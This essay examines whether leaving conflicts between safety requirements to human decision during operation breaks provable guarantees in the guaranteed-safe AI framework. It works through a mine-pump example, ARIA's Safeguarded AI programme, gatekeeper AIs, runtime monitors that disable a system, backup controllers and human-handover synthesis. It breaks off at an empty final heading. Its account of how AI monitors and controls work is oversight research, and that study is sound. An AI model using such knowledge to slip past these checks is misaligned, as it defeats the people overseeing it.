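# Whether leaving requirement conflicts to later human decisions undermines provable AI safety guarantees

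## What a safety proof covers when requirements conflict

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets a written specification. Engineers already apply it to some aircraft and vehicle controllers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending it to far more capable systems, and introduces and defines the term "guaranteed safe AI" for this approach. The paper argues that testing can reveal unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none is left, and that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, much as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

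When a system cannot meet all the requirements in its specification at once, somebody has to decide which requirement to relax. If a person decides while the system is running, the proof may no longer cover what happens next. Fixing and checking the allowed decisions in advance may not solve this problem. Whether the guarantee holds in either case depends on what the proof originally covered.

### What the guarantee is relative to

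Definition 3.1 of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has three components. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, using one or more requirements. It should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The world model mathematically describes how the system's actions can affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. It must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. It must produce quantitative evidence, such as a proof certificate or a bound on the probability of failure.

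An appendix formalizes this. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification is a function ψ(π, m) with values between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if that value falls in a permissible range, say above 0.999. Because the value depends on both m and ψ, a certificate applies only to the world model and specification used in the calculation.

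In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the scheme only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the first of these inputs, the world model, matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the paper's authors, answers that the model has to be sound but need not be complete. For example, a model can support a proof by showing that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature itself. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the model affects the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven to meet the specification should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90% when ε is 0.001 and n is 100. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes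 formal verification as a full guarantee given specified assumptions, and adds that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurances about frontier systems.

The guarantee depends just as strictly on ψ, and this is the dependence that causes trouble when requirements conflict.

### Two requirements and one pump

Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, a paper on software that proposes repairs for conflicting requirements, use a stock example from the field. A controller switches a pump that removes water from a mine. It has two requirements, which the paper writes in temporal logic, where □ means "at every step" and ○ means "at the next step":

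- G₁: □(methane → ○ pump off), because a running pump could set off an explosion.
- G₂: □(high water → ○ pump on), because otherwise the mine may flood.

When methane and high water occur together, the pump cannot be both on and off, so the controller must break one of the requirements. This is called joint infeasibility, which means that no available action or policy satisfies all the requirements together, though each may be satisfiable alone.

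A plain consistency check would miss the problem because the two formulas are consistent. If the water never gets high, a controller can satisfy both by keeping the pump off. Carvalho and colleagues therefore define a conflict by its boundary condition, a circumstance that makes the goals contradict one another given the facts of the domain. Dropping any single goal must remove the contradiction, and the circumstance must not merely restate that the goals fail. For the pump, the boundary condition is that methane and high water occur together at some point.

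In the terms of Definition 3.1, suppose that in the world model the two conditions coincide with probability at least q, whatever the controller does. Then no policy can satisfy both requirements with probability above 1 − q. If q is small, the verifier may still correctly certify the system, because the conflict falls within the tolerated chance of failure. This bound assumes that the controller cannot bring the probability of conflict below q. But a policy that pumps early, while the air is clear, might keep the water low enough that the conflict never arises. Some conflicts that look unavoidable when they occur result from earlier choices, and a verifier that examines whole policies can in principle rule those choices out.

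The guaranteed safe AI framework doesn't require a formal account of everything people value, although a conflict between requirements may suggest that the specification was incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications on a scale whose top, Level 7, encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. But Level 3 covers hand-written specifications for limited properties, and they point out that engineers routinely write specifications for tasks like collision avoidance. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise describes specifications that define which states a system may enter in a particular context, which is much less than specifying all human preferences.

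A specification is complete in the narrower sense relevant here if it gives a usable verdict in every situation the world model contains. ψ always returns a number, but when methane and high water coincide, both pump settings are violations, and the controller still has to choose one. The pump's two-line specification is therefore incomplete, though one extra clause would complete it. A specification of every human value could easily be incomplete too, and would probably contain more conflicts. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, to relieve the pressure to keep optimising. No system can do this when the requirements are jointly infeasible.

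A verifier may also be incomplete, meaning that it fails to certify some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that even for a rule as simple as "never perform the forbidden operation", no checker relying on finite evidence can certify every program that obeys it. For example, a program might search for the solution to a puzzle and perform the operation only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no general procedure can confirm that for every such puzzle. A time limit removes this obstacle, but some programs then take nearly the whole limit to check. These are worst-case results, and simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are adversarial ones. Still, the results imply that a verifier may certify no action even when an acceptable one exists. Asking a human which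 requirement should yield would then be a mistake, because all the requirements can be met.

### Who decides, and when

Many conflicts come to light during design. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, traced inconsistencies to gathering requirements from multiple stakeholders, and held that developers must resolve them sooner or later for the software to succeed. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) gives an example in which a security rule locks a door against anyone without authorisation and a safety rule unlocks it when there is a fire signal. A logic program finds the case in which both rules apply, and the engineers rewrite the security rule so that the door locks only if there is no authorisation and no fire. The verifier can then check the revised specification, and nobody has to resolve the conflict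 during a fire.

Other conflicts appear during operation. The world model may have omitted the situation, someone may have changed the requirements after release, or the designers may have seen the conflict and left it open. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) deals with driving rules that become incompatible on the road. It expresses the rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its method keeps the non-negotiable rules strict and computes the smallest total relaxation of the negotiable ones, which concern the emergency lane, a cyclist and the vehicle behind. Many qualitatively different manoeuvres remain feasible after this step, so a second stage discards those that are worse than another option on some measure of risk or performance and better on none.

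An ex ante priority rule is fixed before operation and determines which requirement yields in a given conflict. In the mine, such a rule might give the gas requirement priority over the water requirement. In an ex post decision, a human chooses which requirement yields after the system has detected the conflict. For example, the mine's controller could call the foreman to decide.

The two cases differ in whether the policy π determines how the conflict is resolved, not in when the conflict arises. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) describes a delivery drone whose safe-landing feature clashes in flight with its path planner. The operator could give landing absolute priority beforehand. Under the paper's method, the drone instead weakens one or both requirements as it flies, accepting a higher risk that the battery runs out before landing,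 and the operator can forbid any battery threshold below 5%. The procedure for weakening requirements was fixed before takeoff, so it is part of π and a verifier could in principle examine it, whereas the foreman's answer is not part of π.

### The objection

The objection to ex post decisions is that a guarantee seems to cover only the easy cases if an unchecked instruction can override it in difficult ones. The verifier established that ψ(π, m) is acceptably high. When the foreman orders the pump on despite the methane, the system switches from π to another policy π′, under a specification ψ′ in which G₁ no longer applies. Nobody has computed ψ′(π′, m), and nobody may even have written down ψ′, including whether the order suspends G₁ for a minute or until further notice. Requirements also tend to conflict in emergencies, so the guarantee lapses when it is most needed and the foreman has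 to decide quickly, perhaps using readings that the system itself supplies.

This is an inference from Definition 3.1 that Dalrymple and colleagues do not make. Their closest discussion is an example about autonomous vehicles with a ranked set of driving rules. But research on systems whose requirements change in operation supports the inference's central premise. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) starts from the observation that when requirements change, the properties being checked must change too. A monitor that keeps the old properties no longer checks whether the system meets its current requirements.

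*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) goes further and treats replacing a drone's specification as a new control problem. One controller meets the old specification φ in its environment. To move to the new specification φ′, the engineers need a second controller, a function that sets the second controller's starting state from the state of the first, and a proof that the swap neither deadlocks nor breaks a separate requirement Θ governing the transition. For example, Θ could require that the drone always be under control to achieve either φ or φ′. The switch therefore needs its own proof even when the new specification is written in logic, and the foreman's order includes neither φ′ nor Θ.

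The same work also shows a limit to the objection. A changed specification can have a proof if someone states the change exactly and there is time to check it. The foreman's order is a problem because nobody has checked it, and an unchecked order from a machine would pose the same problem. Remedies are therefore possible. The framework provides for backup controllers and for modelling people's behaviour, and other researchers have proved guarantees for choices from a list verified in advance.

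### Which guarantee could have survived

An algorithm, a committee or a coin toss in the foreman's place would also have to leave the pump on or off, and either choice would break G₁ or G₂. When no available action satisfies both requirements, no procedure can preserve the original guarantee, so losing that guarantee is not a fair objection to leaving the decision to a human. It is more useful to ask which weaker guarantee still holds.

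*Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) is unusually explicit that it redefines safety. It concerns model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out the first. Under the new definition, one group of constraints may be violated by a bounded amount, while another stays strict. The paper then proves, under stated assumptions, that the system is always safe in this sense. The proof is valid, but it guarantees a weaker form of safety than the original definition required.

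Similarly, the mine controller can still guarantee G₁ and G₂ whenever methane and high water do not coincide. Suppose there is also a third requirement, that an alarm sounds whenever methane is present. The conflict over the pump doesn't affect the alarm, so this requirement can belong to a core specification, a smaller set of requirements that must hold even when the full specification cannot. An unrestricted ex post decision does harm here because a foreman with full control of the system could also silence the alarm, giving up a requirement that the conflict never put at risk. The remaining guarantee is conditional on the foreman deciding correctly. How much an ex post decision weakens the guarantee therefore depends on how much of the system the foreman can change.

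### A priority rule is also a judgement

A priority rule set in advance avoids that loss, and a verifier can prove that the system follows the rule, but not that the rule is right. The literature on the mine pump contains two hand-written repairs. One requires the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane, which lets the mine flood. The other requires it to stop only when there is methane and the water is not high, which risks an explosion. Carvalho and colleagues report that their software can generate both. Both remove the contradiction, and there is no logical reason to prefer either, so someone has to decide whether a flood or an explosion is worse.

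Published priority rules rest on the same kind of choice. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) gives constraints that forbid an action precedence over constraints that require one, and proves that its agent satisfies all of them whenever some action does. In the mine, G₁ forbids running the pump and G₂ requires it, so this rule would keep the pump off and let the water rise. That may well be correct if the miners are out and quite wrong if they are trapped below, but the theorems hold in both cases. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) ranks safety above reaching the target and the target above comfort, which it calls a "very natural interpretation of importance". This ranking is an assumption, though one few people would dispute, and it doesn't help when both of the conflicting requirements are about safety.

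The formal rule may also fail to capture the judgement behind it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents, reports that translations of ordinary-language requirements into logic usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, so verification based on them risks giving false assurance. A foreman who can see that a gas sensor is broken may make a better decision than a rule written the year before would produce.

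The ex ante rule does allow time for scrutiny before anyone's life depends on it. People outside the mine can read it and argue over it, which is presumably what Dalrymple and colleagues want from collective deliberation about risk, and a verifier can trace its consequences. The foreman's order gets neither kind of scrutiny unless somebody has worked out beforehand which orders the foreman may give.

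## Where human decisions enter the guaranteed-safe AI proposals

Under the main proposals for guaranteed safe AI, people decide a great deal, including how much risk is acceptable and whether to deploy a system at all, but they make nearly all of these decisions before the system starts work. After that, the events that change its behaviour are mostly automatic, and no one has a role like that of the foreman who overrules a verified controller.

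### Bargaining before deployment

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published the earliest of these proposals, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in 2022. It separates three jobs: building a world model and finding out what people want, planning with both, and acting in real time. In March 2024 he added a note that a later thesis had made the draft largely outdated. The draft is still relevant here because it explicitly makes an assumption about conflict.

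He calls this assumption the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is permitted or forbidden). It holds that people can identify an understandable set of features of possible futures with two properties. First, if all the features are near 0, humanity is very likely to be safe from existential catastrophe. Second, a system can, with high probability, bring all of them to 0 using technology within the reach of science. The second property is joint feasibility, since a single policy must satisfy every constraint at once.

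davidad finds the hypothesis plausible and expects that, if it is false, people would discover this before deployment, so that the plan would flop without causing a catastrophe. That seems reasonable for a conflict that appears in most modelled futures, but less so for a rare one. If the constraints clash in one future out of a thousand, the hypothesis is still true, and the system still has to do something in that future.

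The rest of the plan describes how people would agree on what to deploy. An agenda-setting system helps their representatives work out which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services called elicitors help people state their wishes in the formal language of the world model, and some look for futures that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would strongly disapprove of. A bargaining solver then calculates what each candidate policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other policy would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. Finally, the stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, and decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by weighted majority vote.

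Bargaining works when everybody can accept somewhat less than they wanted, but it can fail when constraints are absolute. If the solver may only choose a policy that satisfies every stakeholder's constraint, and no such policy exists, it cannot choose one. Before deployment, the stakeholders can soften a constraint and bargain again, but the draft describes no such second round during operation. The deployed policy delegates particular tasks to short-lived policies and sets their goals itself, and the founders might give it a term of "some number of decades".

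### People inside the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues treat what people might do while a system is running mostly as something the proof must account for. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check that the system meets its specification whichever behaviours occur. For example, if a pedestrian may either wait or step into the road, a driverless car has to meet its specification in both cases.

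A foreman's orders are also human behaviour, so a modeller could include the possible orders in the set of human behaviours. Dalrymple and colleagues do not suggest this, and it would be very demanding if his orders were unrestricted, because the guarantee would have to hold under the worst order he could give. This is a reason to limit his orders in advance.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), one method the proposals discuss, gives people a more active part. An AI and a human play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The AI therefore does well by paying attention to the human's feedback. A verifier could check a specification within this game, for instance that the AI is provably beneficial to the human. A correction during operation would then be a move in the game that the proof already allows for.

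The proof would depend on an assumption about how the human's behaviour relates to their preferences, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many of the difficulties of learning rewards from data also apply here. The game also has only one human player. That suits a foreman who wants the mine to be safe, but owners and miners who disagree about which danger is worse would have to settle their disagreement first.

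Their footnote about full satisfaction requires only that the score have an upper limit, at least in theory, so it does not rule out conflicting requirements. Suppose the score is the share of the pump's two requirements that the controller meets. This share can never exceed 1, so the specification meets this condition, even though the controller cannot score above one half when methane and high water occur together.

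### Backups, monitors and expiry dates

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend running a monitor while the AI is in operation. The monitor checks for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disables the AI if it finds any. Disabling the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous, so they also want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, the main system follows a ranked set of rules in the scenarios engineers designed it for. Outside those scenarios, the backup meets a smaller core specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

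This comes close to what the mine needs, because the designers have decided in advance which lesser guarantee should survive. But the backup takes over when the world departs from the model, and the model may accurately describe methane together with high water. The monitor would then detect nothing wrong, and the main controller would be left with two requirements that it cannot meet together. A designer could also have the backup take over when the two requirements conflict. The core specification would still have to leave out either the gas or the water requirement, so somebody would have to choose between them when writing it.

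Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited period. If the verifier has not approved redeployment by the end of that period, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode. They propose this because guarantees over short periods are more reliable and easier to prove. The time limit would also provide a regular opportunity to bring later human decisions within the proof, although they don't present it this way.

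Suppose the mine renews its controller every Monday. If a conflict occurs on Tuesday, the engineers could write a rule for it, verify the revised controller by Friday and start using it the following week, but the foreman needs an answer within minutes. Periodic renewal is therefore better suited to slow changes, such as a new view of how much risk is acceptable. The main text of the paper also doesn't specify who would approve a renewal, or whether that person could change the specification at the same time.

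### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice through a £59m programme. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. One strand of the programme would develop ways for stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, reach bargaining solutions and decide whether to go ahead with each new deployment.

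The thesis also includes a backup policy, which takes over when safety verification of the main policy fails. This trigger is more useful for handling conflicts than one based on signs of an inaccurate model, because verification should also fail when no action meets all the requirements. Dalrymple expects the backup to satisfy the safety specification in more situations by giving up some performance, which resolves conflicts between safety and performance. But if two safety requirements conflict, the backup can't satisfy the specification either, so a designer would need to combine this trigger with the smaller core specification from the driving example.

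ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals for the stakeholder strand, offered £3.4m and came closer to describing the problem of conflicting requirements. It invited research on bargaining methods for "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". One suggestion was to combine several people's specifications into a single function that scores whole courses of events.

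In the mine example, suppose the stakeholders agree that an explosion is ten times as bad as a flood. Leaving the pump off carries a 50% chance of a flood, while running it prevents the flood but carries a chance p of an explosion. The expected loss is 0.5 with the pump off and 10p with it on, so the controller should run the pump whenever p is below 5%. The controller can now always choose an action, and a verifier can check that it follows the agreed weights. But the stakeholders have replaced the guarantee that the pump never runs in methane with a way of weighing the risks that they chose before the emergency.

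ARIA funded six teams in this strand. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists a project led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick on aggregating safety preferences through social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads another on deliberative specifications. Both topics concern what a specification should contain, and ARIA's short descriptions don't mention conflicts that emerge during operation.

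ARIA then changed the programme's direction. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the teams bidding for the main phase of the machine-learning strand, and he expected many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop to arrive anyway. ARIA stopped the selection and expanded its work on modelling and verification tools. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and committed £22m to eight cybersecurity projects. Existing cyber-physical projects could finish, but the cancelled call might have shown how certified controllers handle conflicting physical safety requirements.

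Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a second version of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she confirms that ARIA moved the £18m intended for machine learning to tooling. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

Ammann treats a specification as a set of choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and asks how the people it affects can make those choices in an informed and legitimate way. She wants processes for diverse groups to deliberate, and quantitative bargaining methods that work with incomplete or uncertain information about people's preferences. As in the earlier documents, the goal is a specification that a verifier can check the system against.

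In her plans for automated control, some applications would combine a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour and not only for each component. A backup that is safe on its own may still take over too late. If the proof covers all three components together, it also covers the handover, and the combination counts as a single policy π. A foreman who can intervene is still outside that policy unless the designers model him too.

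Other applications would only support decisions. A planning tool might make recommendations with guarantees relative to a formal model, leaving a person to decide after deployment whether to follow them. The guarantee covers the recommendation, so a person who chooses something else loses it. Ammann more broadly wants people to trust AI in areas that now require human oversight at every step, which suggests fewer human decisions during operation.

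### Harm compared with doing nothing

Both versions of the thesis describe a kind of specification that avoids many conflicts. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Ammann keeps this comparison with inaction. The Open Agency Architecture had a similar provision for an initial period, during which only the effects of the agent's own actions would count.

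Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. Each requirement then has the form

P(harm i occurs under π but would not occur under π₀) ≤ εᵢ.

If the system chooses π₀, this probability is 0 for every harm, because a harm cannot both happen and not happen under the same policy. Doing nothing therefore satisfies any number of such requirements at once, so they can never be jointly infeasible. This conclusion appears in neither thesis, but it follows from the form of the specification.

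For the mine, suppose that doing nothing means leaving the pump off. A flood that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the controller, but an explosion caused by starting the pump does. The comparison therefore acts as a priority rule, set in advance, that favours inaction. This may be sensible for a new controller that nobody depends on yet, but it would be a terrible rule for miners who rely on the pump to stay alive.

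The result also holds only if doing nothing remains an option. A driverless car can stay parked, but it loses that option once it is moving quickly. Other kinds of requirements, such as keeping a power grid supplied, can still conflict with the ones the result covers.

### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* challenges the idea that such guarantees can establish much about the physical world. Ammann quotes several of his objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson argues that the proofs will at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the internal design of the onboard software but not the physical process of landing. He also expects guarantees to hold only for short periods.

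Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but thinks they can still be useful. A guarantee can limit the probability of failure without ruling it out. For example, a proof might show that the chance of a component overheating is at most 1%. A monitor can detect when observations depart from the model and switch the system to a more conservative policy.

She also argues that short-term guarantees can protect a system for much longer if they are checked repeatedly, as in a design called the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system, with a more conservative baseline controller as a backup. Before each step, the verifier looks a short way ahead to check whether the baseline controller could still return the system to safety after that step. If it could not, the baseline controller takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible.

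Both positions are compatible with the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", which means that a system is provably safe given certain assumptions. They differ on how much those assumptions leave out, which affects how often people would have to make decisions later. If Dickson is right, systems will often encounter situations their designers did not model, including unexpected conflicts, and somebody will have to deal with them. But his criticism also applies to a list of permitted decisions, because if engineers verify the list using the same simplified model, it will share the model's mistakes.

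Ammann's reply implies that people would need to intervene less often, since the conservative policy can handle many surprises. The policy can also prevent some conflicts. If pumping early would keep the mine safe, a check on recoverability could force the controller to pump before the methane arrives. But if methane and water both rise whatever the controller does, there may be no state that satisfies both requirements, and so no safe state to return to. Her reply is persuasive about errors in the model, but it doesn't resolve a conflict that the model correctly predicts.

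### The case for keeping later decisions

The best reason for keeping some human decisions during operation is that formal specifications tend to miss part of what people intended. Dalrymple and colleagues say it is difficult to write a specification without a substantial gap of this kind, especially for unprecedented situations, which AI may help create. A measurable substitute for a concept such as harm may work well in ordinary circumstances but fail once a system optimises for it. They use these points to explain why AI safety is difficult, not to argue for human discretion.

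Rules about which requirement should yield have the same problem. People who could not foresee every situation when writing the requirements probably could not foresee every conflict between them either. In an unforeseen conflict, a foreman who understands the reasons for the requirements may decide better by relying on those reasons than by following the rule.

davidad is less confident in human judgement. He describes the informal ways in which people evaluate outcomes as "buggy and inconsistent", since people disagree with one another and may even judge equivalent situations differently. He would prefer a formal property that conservatively limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones. He compares this to the development of laws, which he thinks has done a great deal to reduce harm. But legal systems also have judges to deal with cases that the law did not anticipate,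 so the comparison gives some support to human discretion as well.

Using gaps in specifications to defend human decisions only during conflicts has a further problem. A system can satisfy every requirement and still do something nobody wanted, with no conflict to alert the foreman. The argument therefore supports a general power to intervene at least as strongly as one limited to conflicts, although a general power would put much more of the guarantee at risk. It is easier to defend the limited power by arguing that a conflict has already broken the original guarantee.

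### Who decides during operation

The proposals differ in what causes a system to change its behaviour after deployment:

| Proposal | Human decisions before deployment | Automatic trigger in operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| davidad, 2022 | Trade-offs between stakeholders and a vote on deployment | The policy reaches its time limit | The policy's term ends |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Acceptable risk and the safety specification | The world model appears inaccurate | A backup takes over |
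| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Length of deployment | The period ends without successful re-verification | The system shuts down or enters a safe mode |
| Dalrymple, 2024 | Acceptable risk, specifications and go/no-go decisions | Verification of the main policy fails | A backup policy takes over |
| Ammann, 2026 | Acceptable risk and trade-offs between preferences | The monitor detects a departure from the model | A backup controller takes over, if the system has one |

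In the main texts of these proposals, nobody has the job of deciding what to do when stakeholders' constraints turn out to be impossible to satisfy together during operation. If a backup takes over, its designers have in effect already made the decision, even if they never considered that particular conflict. Ammann wants monitors to reveal anomalies and people to revise specifications as they learn more, but she doesn't say who may suspend a requirement before the revised specification is ready.

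## Controllers that hand an unsolvable conflict to a human

The guaranteed-safe AI proposals don't assign anyone to settle conflicts during operation, but an older design from control engineering does. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) describes a controller that drives a car for as long as it can meet its specification, warns the driver when it may soon be unable to, and then hands over control. Sanjit Seshia co-wrote both this paper and the later *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. After the handover the driver may do anything the car allows, so the ex post decision is completely unrestricted.

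### Reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis builds a controller directly from its specification. Engineers write their assumptions about the environment (A) and their requirements for the controller (R) in temporal logic. An algorithm then treats the environment and the controller as opponents in an infinite game in which the environment moves and the controller replies. If the controller has a strategy that satisfies A → R against every allowed behaviour of the environment, the algorithm outputs that strategy as the controller. Otherwise, it reports that no such strategy exists.

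A failed attempt still produces a useful counterstrategy, which is a plan the environment can follow to force the controller to break a requirement, whatever the controller does. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two abstract signals, which fit the mine if one means that the air is clear and the other that the pump is running. The assumption is that methane keeps coming back. The requirements are that the pump stays off when methane is present and that it runs again and again. If the methane never clears, the assumption holds but the pump must stay off forever, so no controller can guarantee both requirements.

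### Working out when to warn the driver

Li and colleagues based their criteria on a 2013 policy statement by the US road safety regulator. It described cars that drive themselves under some conditions but expect the driver to take over occasionally, with a comfortable time for the transition. They derived four criteria:

- Monitoring: the controller decides whether to call the driver from what has happened so far, without relying on predictions.
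- Advance warning: the call comes at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T represents the driver's response time.
- Minimal intervention: the controller calls the driver only when necessary, weighing the chance that the environment will force a failure against the cost of making a person drive.
- Conditional correctness: the automatic controller avoids unsafe states until it calls the driver, and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

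The algorithm finds the handover points from the counterstrategy:

1. It draws the counterstrategy as a graph. Each node is a situation, and each edge is a move by the environment followed by a reply from the controller.
2. It marks the situations from which the environment can force a failure, either because the controller will have no legal reply to the next move or because the game has entered a loop that keeps a recurring goal out of reach.
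3. It deletes every node fewer than T steps from a marked one, so that no warning comes too late.
4. It gives each remaining edge a cost. Handing over far from a failure costs more, because the person has to drive for longer. An edge costs less if the environment had many other moves available, since this particular move was then less likely.
5. It finds the cheapest set of edges whose removal cuts every path from the start to a failure.

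Each edge in this set stands for something the environment might do, such as another car changing lane. The algorithm adds the assumption B that none of these things happen and runs the synthesis again, which produces a controller satisfying (A and B) → R. A simple monitor calls the driver when B is violated. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm yields either a fully automatic controller or a combination of controller, monitor and human that meets all four criteria.

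However, an added assumption can rule out too much. In the mine version of their illustration, methane never appears after the first step under B, but keeps coming back under A. These cannot both be true, and an implication with an impossible premise always holds, so even a controller that never ran the pump would satisfy the new specification. Li and colleagues use the example only to explain the graph and don't discuss this consequence, but someone would need to check for it before relying on the proof.

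### One step of warning

In the driving example, a self-driving car must keep another car in view without hitting anything. The road is divided into squares, and the self-driving car can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. A third car can cut in between them, blocking both the view and the path, and no automatic controller can prevent this. The algorithm finds three combinations of moves by the other two cars that could lead to trouble, and the monitor calls the driver as soon as it observes one of them.

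In this example T is 1, so the driver gets one step of warning. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If a step lasted half a second, T would have to be 5 to allow for the slowest drivers. But the theorem assumes that the starting position is at least T steps from any marked situation. Here a marked situation is only one step away, so the theorem wouldn't cover even a two-step warning.

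Reaction time is also only part of what a driver needs. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a driver who is watching the road may not yet understand what is happening, and that wanting to step in is different from being able to handle the car. Each of these takes its own time to develop. In her example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may be ready, or may just trust the car or want to cooperate.

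The car could ask another question, but that would take up some of the driver's attention and the remaining time. Feng considers it an unsolved problem how much evidence a car should seek before it hands over control. Feng also argues that the car must meet its safety constraints throughout the exchange, not only after it gets an answer. Li and colleagues treat T as a fixed number supplied in advance, but if Feng is right, the time a driver needs depends partly on what the car asks.

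### After the handover

The theorem guarantees nothing about what happens after the driver takes control. Li and colleagues represent the driver as a component with the same inputs and outputs as the automatic controller, but say that the driver's behaviour could be "any arbitrary relation" between the two. The driver's commands replace the controller's, and the driver can take over at any time, even without a warning. The proof also assumes that the driver takes over within the time allowed.

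Assuming a perfect driver would not restore the original guarantee. The counterstrategy defeats every series of replies, including a human's, as long as the human has the same information and controls as the machine. Either the driver or the automatic controller might still succeed if the other cars happen to make way. To do reliably better than the controller, the driver must know or be able to do something that the model left out, or give up one of the requirements.

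A person's extra knowledge can be an advantage, since a person may see further than the car's sensors, and Li and colleagues mention limited sensor range as a problem for real controllers. In their example, though, the sensible response is probably to give up a requirement by letting the other car go. An automatic controller could presumably have done this while still avoiding a crash. A driver determined to keep the other car in view might swerve round the car in between and risk a crash, even though the requirement to avoid one could still have been met.

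Li and colleagues considered letting the controller override the driver but judged it unsafe, because it is hard to model the environment fully. This worry is reasonable, but leaving control with the driver assumes that the driver will decide well. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018) describes the usual form of this assumption, that a trained operator in perfect health will issue plausible commands. It also warns that emergencies undermine the case for giving the operator full authority.

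### Replacing the assumption with an error rate

Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounds on the probability of failure as evidence, so one could try to measure how often people decide wrongly and put that figure into the calculation. If conflicts occur at a rate λ, and the human gets a fraction p of them wrong, the failure rate is

λ × p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mine has one conflict per 1,000 hours and the foreman makes one wrong decision in 100. If every wrong decision causes a failure, there will be one failure per 100,000 hours. To meet a target of one failure per 10 million hours, the foreman could make only one wrong decision in 10,000.

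Such a low rate would be very hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that p is no higher than one in 10,000, the foreman would need to make about 30,000 correct decisions in a row. With one conflict per 1,000 hours, this would take 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years at a single mine. Testing the whole system directly against its target failure rate would take just as long, so measuring the foreman's errors in normal operation saves no time. A simulator could present conflicts much more often, but a foreman who expects one every few minutes may behave quite differently from one who has seen nothing unusual for weeks.

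The mine could also meet the target by having fewer conflicts. If they occurred once per 100,000 hours, one wrong decision in 100 would be good enough. This is an argument for minimal intervention and for controllers that act early to prevent conflicts. But the foreman would then face a conflict only about once in 11 years of continuous operation and would have little practice at resolving them, so one can't assume that p stays the same when λ is reduced.

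### Published estimates of human error

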